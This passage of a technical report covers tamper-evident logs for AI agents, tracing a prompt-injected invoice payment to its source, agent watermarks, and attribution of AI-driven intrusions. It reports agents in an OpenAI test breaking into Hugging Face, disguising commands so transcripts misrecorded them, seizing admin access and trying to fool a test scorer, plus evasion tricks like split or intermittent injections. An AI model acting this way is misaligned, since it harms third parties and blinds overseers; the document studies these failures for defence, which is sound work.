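Proposed formats cover much of this list. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format to the IETF that requires 11 fields in each entry, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. The model's name and a hash of its input are optional, so a log can follow the format without showing which model was used or what input it received. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental recording system with fifteen kinds of record, including model calls, tool calls, file changes, human approvals and the software environment.

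### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. For example, a toy hash function multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the number in the current entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the current entry's digest.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | New digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice for 18,400 euros arrives | 0 | 67 |
| 2 | Assistant requests payment to account 4417 | 67 | 36 |
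| 3 | Clerk number 25 approves | 36 | 83 |

For the second entry, 7 × 67 + 4417 = 4886, which leaves a remainder of 36. If someone later changes the account from 4417 to 9902, the second entry's digest becomes 89, but the third entry still contains 36, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. Under this toy function, changing the account to 4514 would also give 36 and go undetected, but SHA-256 rules out such matches in practice.

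Some changes leave no broken link, even with SHA-256. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, with no trace of the approval. Someone who can edit the whole log can also change 4417 to 9902, write 89 into the third entry and recalculate that entry's digest, which becomes 66. All the links then match. Signing each entry stops an intruder who lacks the key from rewriting entries, but the key holder, usually the operator, can sign the new versions. Either change can be detected only if someone else has kept the original final digest, 83.

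Sharif therefore recommends ending each session with a closing entry that contains a hash of all the links, and storing that hash in a separate system. If the agent crashes, the session has no closing entry, and monitoring software should add a substitute. Someone who deletes the last few entries along with the closing entry can make the deletion look like a crash. An investigator should be suspicious of a session that appears to have crashed just after a payment.

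### Merkle trees and short proofs

To check one entry against a chain's final digest, an auditor needs every later entry too. If the firm's bank wanted to check a single approval, the firm might have to hand over thousands of entries about other suppliers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

Suppose the log has a fourth entry with the bank's reference number, 330. In a toy tree, each entry's digest is the remainder when its number is divided by 97, which gives 67, 52, 25 and 39. Combining two digests means multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. The first pair gives 36, the second gives 20, and combining these gives the root, 78.

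An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to a log with a given root. To prove that the clerk's approval is in the log, the firm sends the bank that entry and two digests, 39 and 36. The bank computes the entry's digest, 25, combines it with 39 to get 20, then combines 36 with 20 to get 78. If this matches the root the bank already has, the bank knows the approval is in the log without seeing the other entries.

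Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairs, so a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with all the entries of a shorter one. Suppose an auditor saved the root, 36, when the log had two entries. The firm now claims that the log has four entries and a root of 78. It sends the digest of the second pair, 20, and the auditor combines 36 with 20 to get 78. The first two entries therefore haven't changed. If the firm had changed 4417 to 9902, the new root would be 61. With a real hash function, the firm could not find a digest that combines with 36 to give 61.

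Crosby and Wallach applied trees of this kind to tamper-evident logs in 2009. In their design, the log's owner regularly publishes signed roots, and auditors request proofs that later roots are consistent with earlier ones. The size of both kinds of proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes. The design depends on auditors keeping old roots and asking for the proofs, because a firm can rebuild the whole tree unnoticed if nobody outside the firm has a root.

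### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey published a way to protect old entries from someone who later breaks into the logging machine. The machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted second machine keeps a copy. The logging machine uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the first entry. It then hashes the key to produce the key for the second entry and erases the first key. It repeats these steps for each new entry.

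An intruder who takes over after entry 100 will find only the key for entry 101. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the intruder can't calculate valid codes for altered versions of entries 1 to 100. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The second machine can still check those entries, because it can derive every later key from the first one.

The intruder can still forge entries from 101 onwards, or delete the latest entries and pretend the machine stopped early. The scheme also does nothing against an operator who keeps the first key, so it cannot stop a firm from falsifying its own log.

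### Outside timestamps and witnesses

Timestamps from an outside authority give some protection even against the key holder. Suppose the firm sends its latest root to a time-stamping authority every hour. If an administrator rewrites one of Monday's entries on Friday, the root changes, and the authority will not issue a Monday timestamp for the new root. The administrator can still change a new entry before the next timestamp, so a firm with valuable transactions might timestamp more often.

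A dishonest operator can get around this by preparing two logs from the start, one containing a payment to 4417 and the other a payment to 9902. The authority will timestamp both roots on Monday, because it doesn't check what they represent. The operator can then show one log to the supplier and the other to the bank, which is called a split view. Each log will pass every check.

The same problem affects Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, its designers suggested that users compare the roots they receive, but left the method for later work. NovaFabric uses a solution from Syta and colleagues, in which independent witnesses sign each root. Each witness stores the last root it signed and requires a consistency proof before signing the next.

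Suppose the firm's log has four witnesses, and the supplier and the bank accept a root only if at least three have signed it. The operator can get three signatures on each of two conflicting roots only if at least two witnesses sign both, so the split view fails if no more than one witness is dishonest. The witnesses see only roots and proofs, so a competitor of the firm could serve as a witness without learning about the firm's payments.

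### False entries with valid hash chains

These methods protect an entry only after the harness has written it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes a false record. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then modified aider to falsify the log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph falsely saying that the agent had reported rerunning the tests and that they all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered exactly what aider had written.

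A harness can also omit events from its log without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason and one other, 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5 produced logs with missing tool calls. In total, 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%) were missing. An investigator reading one of these logs would see no gap in the sequence of events.

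Dai and colleagues also audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log that the framework wrote itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that. One of the three added a checksum, but calculated it over its own log.

Language models carried out this audit and had to quote the relevant code for each verdict. A second company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The main human check covered other properties of the frameworks. Four of the sixteen frameworks had seen almost no development in the previous year. The audit also excluded Claude Code because its source is not public. Still, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reached a similar conclusion from the documentation of eleven tools that record agents'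 activity. In June 2026, none of them offered cryptographic evidence of tampering.

### How often readers noticed an alteration

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can spot a false log entry from its context. They ran 14 coding tasks twice in each of five harnesses, which produced 140 logs. They then copied 115 of these and made one change to each copy. They deleted a message or tool result, altered one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one), or added something that never happened. Three language models and a panel of 20 people judged the originals and the altered copies without seeing the two versions side by side.

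| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered logs. Even at Claude's 5% false-alarm rate, most flags would be wrong if only 1% of a firm's logs were altered.

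The researchers improved their editing software to make the alterations hard to spot. A Claude model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one 84% of the time before these improvements and only 57.5% of the time after them. The results therefore apply to an attacker who takes care to adjust details such as timestamps and token counts.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. In a separate test, the researchers asked two of the models directly whether the logs from the modified aider were faithful. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its doubts did not help identify omissions. Claude did much better on the logs with the added paragraph about passing tests, doubting all 14. DeepSeek doubted 11 of those 14, the same number as for the honest logs.

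The models were better at explaining what had gone wrong in the code. With the log, they identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% from the finished code alone. But they overstated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words. Claude reported that 87% of the passages it cited rested on something else, but only 69% did. The reported and true figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. An investigator who asks a model to summarise a log may therefore get a correct and confident explanation that relies mostly on the suspected agent's own account.

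### A second writer

A second writer is a process outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. Dai and colleagues built one in which a proxy on the connection to the model saves each request and reply, while monitoring software at the boundary with the environment records each process the agent starts and each file it changes. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

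Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. It flags entries found only in the ledger as possible omissions, and entries found only in the log (the "reverse check") as possible fabrications or rewrites. Suppose the model requests a payment to 4417 and the harness logs a request for 9902. The first check would report that the request for 4417 is missing from the log, and the reverse check would report that the model never sent the request for 9902.

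Each log format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the log into comparable pieces. It may also need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds. In the first large test, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations. But with only the exemptions chosen beforehand, the reverse check also flagged 37 of 115 honest logs. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exemptions after seeing the logs, so that figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform on new logs.

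They therefore fixed all the rules in advance and ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. This time the checks found 64 of 66 alterations: 19 of 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The other comparison reported missing items in 15 of those logs, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had really dropped.

The researchers also tested whether the reverse check raised no false alarms only because it almost never reports anything. They compared 199 honest logs from the two tests with the ledgers of different runs, and the check flagged every one. They later tested the other two harnesses under the same rules, which brought the total to 140 unaltered logs with no false alarms. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, which could mean up to 200 false alarms a day for a firm with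 10,000 daily logs.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the same log succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A harness could therefore repeat a genuine "bank details checked" message beside a second payment. A one-line fix caught all 50 attempts in the second round, including 19 that reused genuine text, but it also flagged 2 of 21 logs without fabrications from one harness.

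### Why the ledger covers both boundaries

A ledger that records only model traffic can be wrong if the harness also gives the model false information. Suppose the harness sends money to 9902 but reports to the model that it went to 4417. The proxy will record the false message, and the ledger will match the false log.

Dai and colleagues tested this with a program that changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them. The model side of the ledger contained the false result, but the environment side had recorded the test process's exit code, which showed the failure. The check caught all 11 runs with a failed result to change and flagged none of the 14 honest runs.

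The purchasing firm would need to record the contents of each payment request and outgoing email at a gateway that the harness can't alter, or use the bank's records. An exit code would be of little use, because a payment program can finish successfully after paying the wrong account. Seyedkazemi Ardebili mentions a related design, *Notarized Agents*, in which the service that receives a call signs a receipt for it. Under this design, the bank could give the firm a signed receipt for the account number the bank received.

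### What the second writer can miss

The environment side of the ledger records a program's exit code but not its output. The model side records the output only if the harness sends it to the model. The harness never sends the last tool result of a run, so the ledger has no record of that output. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test was in a last tool result. A payment confirmation could easily be the last result in a purchasing run, which is another reason to record it at the gateway.

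The method also assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model without going through the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 test, the researchers enforced this by cutting off every other network connection. A firm that installs a proxy but leaves the harness with ordinary internet access wouldn't have the same protection.

The operator controls the ledger and could rewrite it together with the log, so the best check on the operator is the model provider's copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 test, and each one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, which receive streamed replies, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. Where the provider keeps no copy, outsiders have to trust the operator.

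The provider's copy could also expose a dishonest relay, because the ledger and the log would contain the relay's altered reply while the provider kept the original.

*Hearsay* is a preprint, and its tests used only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with no email and no attempts to steal money. The comparison should work for a purchasing assistant, because such an assistant also has to call a model and act through tools. But its log formats would need new rules, and the false-alarm rate might differ.

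### NovaFabric and the IETF draft

NovaFabric does more than the *Agent Audit Trail* format to protect a log after the agent has finished. It packages the records of a run, signs the package, gets a timestamp from an outside source and adds the package to a Merkle log. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, verification caught all three kinds of tampering he tried. He designed the packages so that an outsider could check them with ordinary tools, but no independent verifier has yet done so.

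NovaFabric still depends on honest recording. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that someone who holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. In ten test scenarios, the system captured every expected model call and every expected call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. But it captured only about 65% of the expected kinds of evidence, because it doesn't yet support some of them.

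The logging system also drops records when its storage is full, so that logging never delays the agent. This is sensible for a chatbot, but a firm might prefer its purchasing assistant to stop making payments until the log works again. Otherwise an attacker could fill the storage and then make a payment that goes unrecorded.

The *Agent Audit Trail* draft describes a format, not a working system. Signatures are optional and use the agent's own key. The draft recommends but doesn't require an outside copy of each session's hash, so a firm could follow the format and still rewrite its log unnoticed. Combining the format with a second writer would address more of the problem than either NovaFabric or the draft does alone.

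The draft is also an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard. Anyone can submit one, and publication doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it, so a supplier who advertises compliance with the draft is claiming only to follow one person's proposal. Sharif's March 2026 version was due to expire on September 29.

### Storage cost and personal data

Dai and colleagues calculate that a second writer's ledger has to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. Their software used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite the whole log file at every step and the software saved each version. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each model call.

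Personal data is a harder problem, because a log with full inputs contains customers' emails, bank details and perhaps private remarks unrelated to the payment. A second writer creates another copy of all this. The firm may have to delete some of it on request, but removing an entry breaks the hash chain.

The usual solution is to store the content separately and put only its hash in the chain. If a supplier's employee asks the firm to delete an email, the firm erases the text and keeps the hash, and the chain still verifies. If the supplier later produces its own copy of the email, an investigator can hash that copy to check whether the assistant received exactly the same text. Without a copy, investigators cannot search the email for hidden instructions, because its text cannot be recovered from the hash.

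Sharif's draft requires this separation and forbids raw inputs and outputs in log entries. The ledger in *Hearsay* stores full messages, but its chain covers only their hashes, so the owner could erase a message without breaking the chain. The owner would first have to lift a database rule that blocks all changes and deletions.

A hash can still reveal short or predictable content. If the log contains a plain hash of the last four digits of an account number, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. The draft acknowledges that hashed data can still be personal, but its fields use plain SHA-256. A firm can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, storing that value with the content, and erasing both together.

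Sometimes the log entry itself contains personal data, such as a clerk's name in an explanation of why they overruled the assistant. Under the draft, a "tombstone" replaces such an entry and keeps its identifier, time, link to the previous entry and original hash. The tombstone's hash doesn't match the link in the next entry, so the validator uses the saved original hash instead.

A dishonest administrator could use this exception to hide a payment by replacing the entry for account 9902 with a tombstone that cites a privacy request. The chain would still pass verification, even if the stated reason were false, because the next entry's link covers the original entry, not the tombstone. An investigator would see that someone had deleted an entry, but not what it contained. The firm should log each deletion as a new entry, keep the request that led to it, and require approval from someone who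 doesn't manage the log.

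## Tracing a manipulation to its source

Even with a complete log, finding out who caused the payment to 9902 means answering four questions, each with its own kind of evidence:

| Question | Possible evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which passage caused the output? | Without one line of the attachment, the assistant pays 4417 | Who wrote the line |
| Which model or agent produced it? | The provider's copy of the reply | Who or what steered the model |
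| Which account or machine delivered it? | Mail logs that lead to the billing clerk's mailbox | Who had logged in |
| Which person or organisation is responsible? | Bank records, seized devices, testimony | Often the motive |

The answers can point to different parties. For example, a thief might have sent the line from the supplier's real mailbox through somebody else's computer.

### Removing passages and running the model again

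The most direct way to find the passage is to remove one document at a time, run the model again and see whether 9902 still appears. This requires the exact input and the same model version and settings. Because the model's output is partly random, the investigator has to repeat each test.

Suppose hidden text in the invoice gives 9902 as the supplier's new account. The investigator runs each version 20 times:

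| Document removed | Runs that requested payment to 9902 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Email body | 18 |
| Invoice attachment | 0 |
| Vendor list | 19 |
| Payment procedure | 17 |
| Saved memory | 18 |

The attached invoice is the most likely source, since differences of one run could easily be chance. But the zero could also mean that the assistant had nothing to pay without the invoice. To find out, the investigator should put the invoice back and remove only the hidden line. If the assistant then pays 4417 in all 20 runs, that line caused the change.

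A careful thief could also plant the same number in the assistant's memory. Removing either copy alone would then change nothing, because the other would still work. The investigator would have to remove both at once, and finding the right pair might mean searching through many combinations of documents. Five documents allow 32 combinations, and a hundred allow more than 10³⁰.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with duplicates by averaging a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents. The attachment raises the rate of payments to 9902 from 0 to 90% if it is added before the memory, but has no effect if it is added afterwards, so each copy gets a score of 45%. ContextCite, a method from 2024, approximates such effects by removing random sets of passages and fitting a linear formula to the results. A few dozen runs can be enough if only a few passages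 matter.

*TracLLM* (2025) reports that existing methods such as Shapley values are too inaccurate or too slow for long inputs, and proposes an informed search. A simple search of this kind gives the model half of the passages, checks whether 9902 still appears, and repeats this on the half that produces it. If only one of 1,024 passages is responsible, the search takes ten rounds.

*AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. Software can calculate these weights from the recorded input and answer, without generating a new answer for every combination of passages. However, the investigator needs access to the model's internals, which customers of Claude or ChatGPT don't have. An open model could process the same text, but its attention weights would show only what influenced that model. A passage can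 also receive a lot of attention without changing the answer, so it makes sense to use attention to find likely passages, then remove them to check whether the answer changes.

Besides planting duplicates, an attacker who expects an investigation can write an instruction that works only occasionally. If it succeeds 2% of the time, 20 reruns have a 67% chance of never reproducing the payment, and the investigator would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The attacker can also split the account number, putting "99" in one document and "02" in another, so that neither contains the whole number. High accuracy on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a tracing method will work against a thief who has practised against it, as it was for the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

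### Identifying the model or the account

A developer can train its model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, so that it can recognise the model behind another company's service. This is often called a model fingerprint, and is unrelated to the fingerprint of a picture. If a service answers a meaningless string with the expected "blue heron 71", it probably runs a copy of that model. Further training may erase the response, and an operator who suspects a test can block odd prompts. A match is also evidence only about the model the service is running now, which may not be the one that wrote an email last month.

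A watermark could identify the customer if the provider gave each account its own mark. A 20-bit payload can distinguish 1,048,576 accounts, but a longer payload needs a longer text. The provider could instead give each account its own key and test a suspicious text against all of them. With a million keys and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 per key, about 100 innocent accounts would match. To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, the per-key rate would have to be about one in 100 million.

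Privacy is also a good argument against per-user marks, because a provider could use them to link anonymous writing to a customer. A mark would still identify only the account, which a thief may have taken over, and a forger might be able to copy the mark.

Agents pose a further difficulty because their logs mostly record actions, not the exact words the model generated, so researchers have begun to put marks in the actions. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the capacity of an earlier scheme, AgentMark, at about 50 bits of identifying information in a long household task but only 1.68 bits in a short tool-use task. Encoding a 20-bit account number would therefore take about 12 of the short tasks.

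### A log that a reseller has edited

TRACE addresses a dispute between a developer and a reseller. The reseller licenses the developer's agent, sells it under another name and keeps the logs. TRACE puts two watermarks in the agent's record, because the reseller could delete a developer's signature from the logs.

The choice mark affects which action the agent takes when several are reasonable, such as opening the invoice or checking the vendor list. Software uses a secret key and the preceding action to choose, much as Gumbel-max sampling does for words, and each action keeps its original probability. If the reseller deletes a record, only the next choice loses its mark.

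Normally, one record follows each decision and contains its result. To add the count mark, the software inserts a redundant record after some decisions, chosen using a second key and each decision's position in the log. Rewording the log doesn't change the number of records. An unmarked log has a 50% chance of matching the key at each decision, so the chance of 30 matches in a row is about one in a billion.

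Gao and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. The marks had little effect on the share of tasks completed, which was 83.6% with them and 82.4% without them in one set of household tasks. The researchers then edited logs from short tool-use tasks as a reseller might. They counted a mark as detected if its score, in standard deviations above chance, was at least 2:

| Edit | Choice mark | Count mark |
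|---|---|---|
| None | 11.34 | 14.34 |
| 70% of result records deleted | 4.06 | Below 2 |
| Every action replaced by a plausible alternative | −3.51 | 14.34 |

Both marks failed when the researchers deleted 70% of the result records and rewrote at least 60% of the actions. They also failed under one milder combination of the two edits.

These scores pool more than a hundred logs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the choice mark identified 87% to 94% of single household logs, which contain more than 20 decisions each. The short tasks averaged only 1.4 usable decisions, and the count mark needed ten logs together to succeed every time. A purchasing assistant's log of a single payment would probably be too short to identify.

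The scheme assumes that the reseller lacks the keys, that the verifier knows which actions were available at each step, and that the sequence of decisions in the log is genuine. Gao and colleagues argue that a reseller can't erase both marks without spoiling the product. That seems too optimistic, because the extra records are redundant by design. A reseller who learned to recognise them could delete only those, erasing the count mark without losing anything useful, and then rewrite the actions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller might target deletions this way, but their tests deleted records at random.

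The proposed solution is to compare the edited log with an independent record of what the agent did. A developer that has such a record may not need the watermark. Watermarks are more useful for deciding whether a suspicious log is worth investigating, although a developer could not tell from a missing watermark which other agent the reseller had used.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

In July 2026, investigators had to trace an attack by AI agents across several companies' systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems. It had analysed more than 17,000 logged events and could reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the agents had touched. But it still didn't know which model powered the agents, or whether that model was open or ran on a provider's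 servers.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Tracing the connection to its source would therefore have led to that customer, who was another victim, not the attacker.

OpenAI also had evidence but had not yet connected it with the attack. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff linked the activity to a test of its models' hacking abilities. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used.

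OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI recognised its own role. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

If the agents had found the matching credentials in public, the match alone would have been weak evidence, because another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI accordingly wrote that the match made a shared incident "possible". Two companies had also found the same server name and storage account in separate investigations, which made coincidence much less likely.

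While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face had also recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's sandbox. It compared these with its own logs. Its technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions over five days, and Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of them, about 95% ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

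The researchers used more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they searched them for the action that produced each of 100 random messages. They concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages.

Most transcripts were missing some activity, however, and more than 7% contained commands that agents had disguised so that the record didn't match what had run. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique. It found no successful deletion of messages but couldn't rule it out, because the agents had gained administrator access to the message system by July 19 and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until July 20.

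The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. METR reports that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that this method would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. The researchers checked passages by hand where they could, but say they did not have time to read everything themselves.

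They also couldn't rerun the agents with some of the input removed, because OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

Knowing which models attacked did not explain why. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's account seems better supported because METR had the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Both explanations involve cheating on the test.

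Legal responsibility is a separate question. Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended, but a court would probably care about what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. By OpenAI's account, staff responding to an alert on June 27 linked suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken over the server the agents were misusing, and testing resumed two days later. METR neither confirms nor disputes this part of the account, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response.

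### Preserving evidence in the first hours

Stopping an attack can destroy the evidence needed to trace it. On July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down software the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. They also preserved the files in the outside storage account before removing them from public view, and those files provided the link to Hugging Face.

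METR saw no messages from an earlier period, between June 26 and July 6. OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh server on July 6 had erased the old message board, though OpenAI also says it preserved the compromised server's storage on July 5.

In the invoice case, the firm should first call its bank, because a transfer may still be reversible. It should then suspend the assistant without deleting or reinstalling anything, and preserve evidence in roughly this order:

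1. Copy whatever will disappear soonest, such as the running session and temporary files.
2. Export the original email with its headers and attachment, and save the DKIM public key before the supplier replaces it.
3. Copy the harness log, the second writer's ledger, the vendor list and the assistant's memory, including their edit histories.
4. Ask the model provider, the relay, the supplier and the bank to keep their records, which they might otherwise delete on schedule.
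5. Record the exact model version and settings, and ask the provider to keep that version available.
6. Hash every copy, have an outside authority timestamp the hashes, and write down who handled each copy and when.

Investigators should work on duplicates, since opening a mailbox or restarting an assistant can change the original.

### GTG-1002 and the missing indicators

In the Hugging Face case, two companies could compare records. The public had much less evidence for judging the attribution in November 2025, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and called the group GTG-1002. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, says human operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30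 organisations.

As the provider, Anthropic was well placed to know which model the attackers had used and through which accounts. Linking those accounts to a government requires other evidence, such as payments, connections to known servers or targets similar to those of an earlier campaign.

Anthropic stated its conclusion with "high confidence", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, which also quotes a security consultant complaining that the company gave no hint of how it reached that conclusion. CyberScoop quotes Kevin Beaumont, a UK security researcher, criticising the report for containing no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses or file hashes that other organisations can look for in their own logs. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also lists these indicators among the report's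 main omissions, since the best reports of this kind usually include them.

One critic dismissed the report as marketing because he thought it exaggerated what AI can do, which has no bearing on who ran the campaign. The objection that Anthropic didn't publish indicators is more relevant, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. Publishing them would have let other companies look for matches like those that connected OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face. But a matching server address would have linked two intrusions only to each other, not to a government.

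Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to a copy of the outlet's article in the AI Incident Database. It may have had reason to stay silent, since attackers can learn from published indicators which of their methods a company can detect.

Anthropic gave more of its reasoning in a later case. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) links a group the company calls GTG-20006 to Russian espionage. It cites a Russian-speaking operator who used the handle "JackPoterz", that operator's methods and choice of targets, and agreement with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. Outsiders can at least compare these details with what they know, although anyone can adopt a handle.

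### Confidence levels and false flags

MITRE describes the group behind the GTG-1002 campaign as a "likely China nexus" actor. This sounds weaker than Anthropic's "high confidence", but the two phrases may mean different kinds of things. In the standard that US intelligence agencies use, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while a confidence level describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that something is only 60% probable. MITRE and Anthropic may not have followed this standard. MITRE's "China nexus" is also a broader claim than Anthropic's "state-sponsored", since it could include a criminal group with no government backing.

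Analysts also have to consider false flags, evidence that an attacker plants to incriminate someone else. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained data copied from North Korean malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the copied data didn't match the rest of the program, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

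The easier a clue is to fake, the less it should count. Language is now especially easy to fake, because anyone can use a chatbot to write fluent Chinese or Russian comments. Working hours are nearly as easy to fake, by scheduling when the agents run. A link to a server that a group has controlled for years is harder to fake, and matching records at several independent companies are harder still.

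The firm should therefore state its confidence separately for each question about the invoice. It might have high confidence that the hidden line caused the payment request, because removing the line changed the result in every run. It might have moderate confidence that a thief had taken over the billing clerk's mailbox, based on one login from an unfamiliar address. If account 9902 were in the name of the clerk's brother, he could be the thief, or the thief could have opened the account in his name to frame the clerk.

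## Choosing measures by legal duty and attacker's cost

The law requires the firm to adopt some measures, whether or not they would have kept the 18,400 euros out of account 9902. In the EU, these duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, most of which has applied since August 2, 2026. Under the Act, the operator is a "deployer", and a "provider" is any company that puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name, so a firm that builds an assistant on somebody else's model can be a provider.

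### Marking duties in the EU

Providers must add a machine-readable mark to generated audio, images, video and text and offer a way to detect it. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the marking deadline to December 2 for systems on the market before August 2. That extension has now expired, as the law firm William Fry notes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

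A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June, describes how to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, signatories must generally use both signed, timestamped metadata and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text needs no metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark either. Signatories must also offer a detector, usually for free, and make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems by February 2, 2027. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's description of the metadata.

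Fingerprinting and logging are optional under the Code. A log of everything a system generates would help an investigator more than either compulsory mark, because it could lead to a user account, while the marks only have to record that AI made or altered the content. Wilson Sonsini points out that the Code asks that such logs protect privacy but doesn't explain in detail how.

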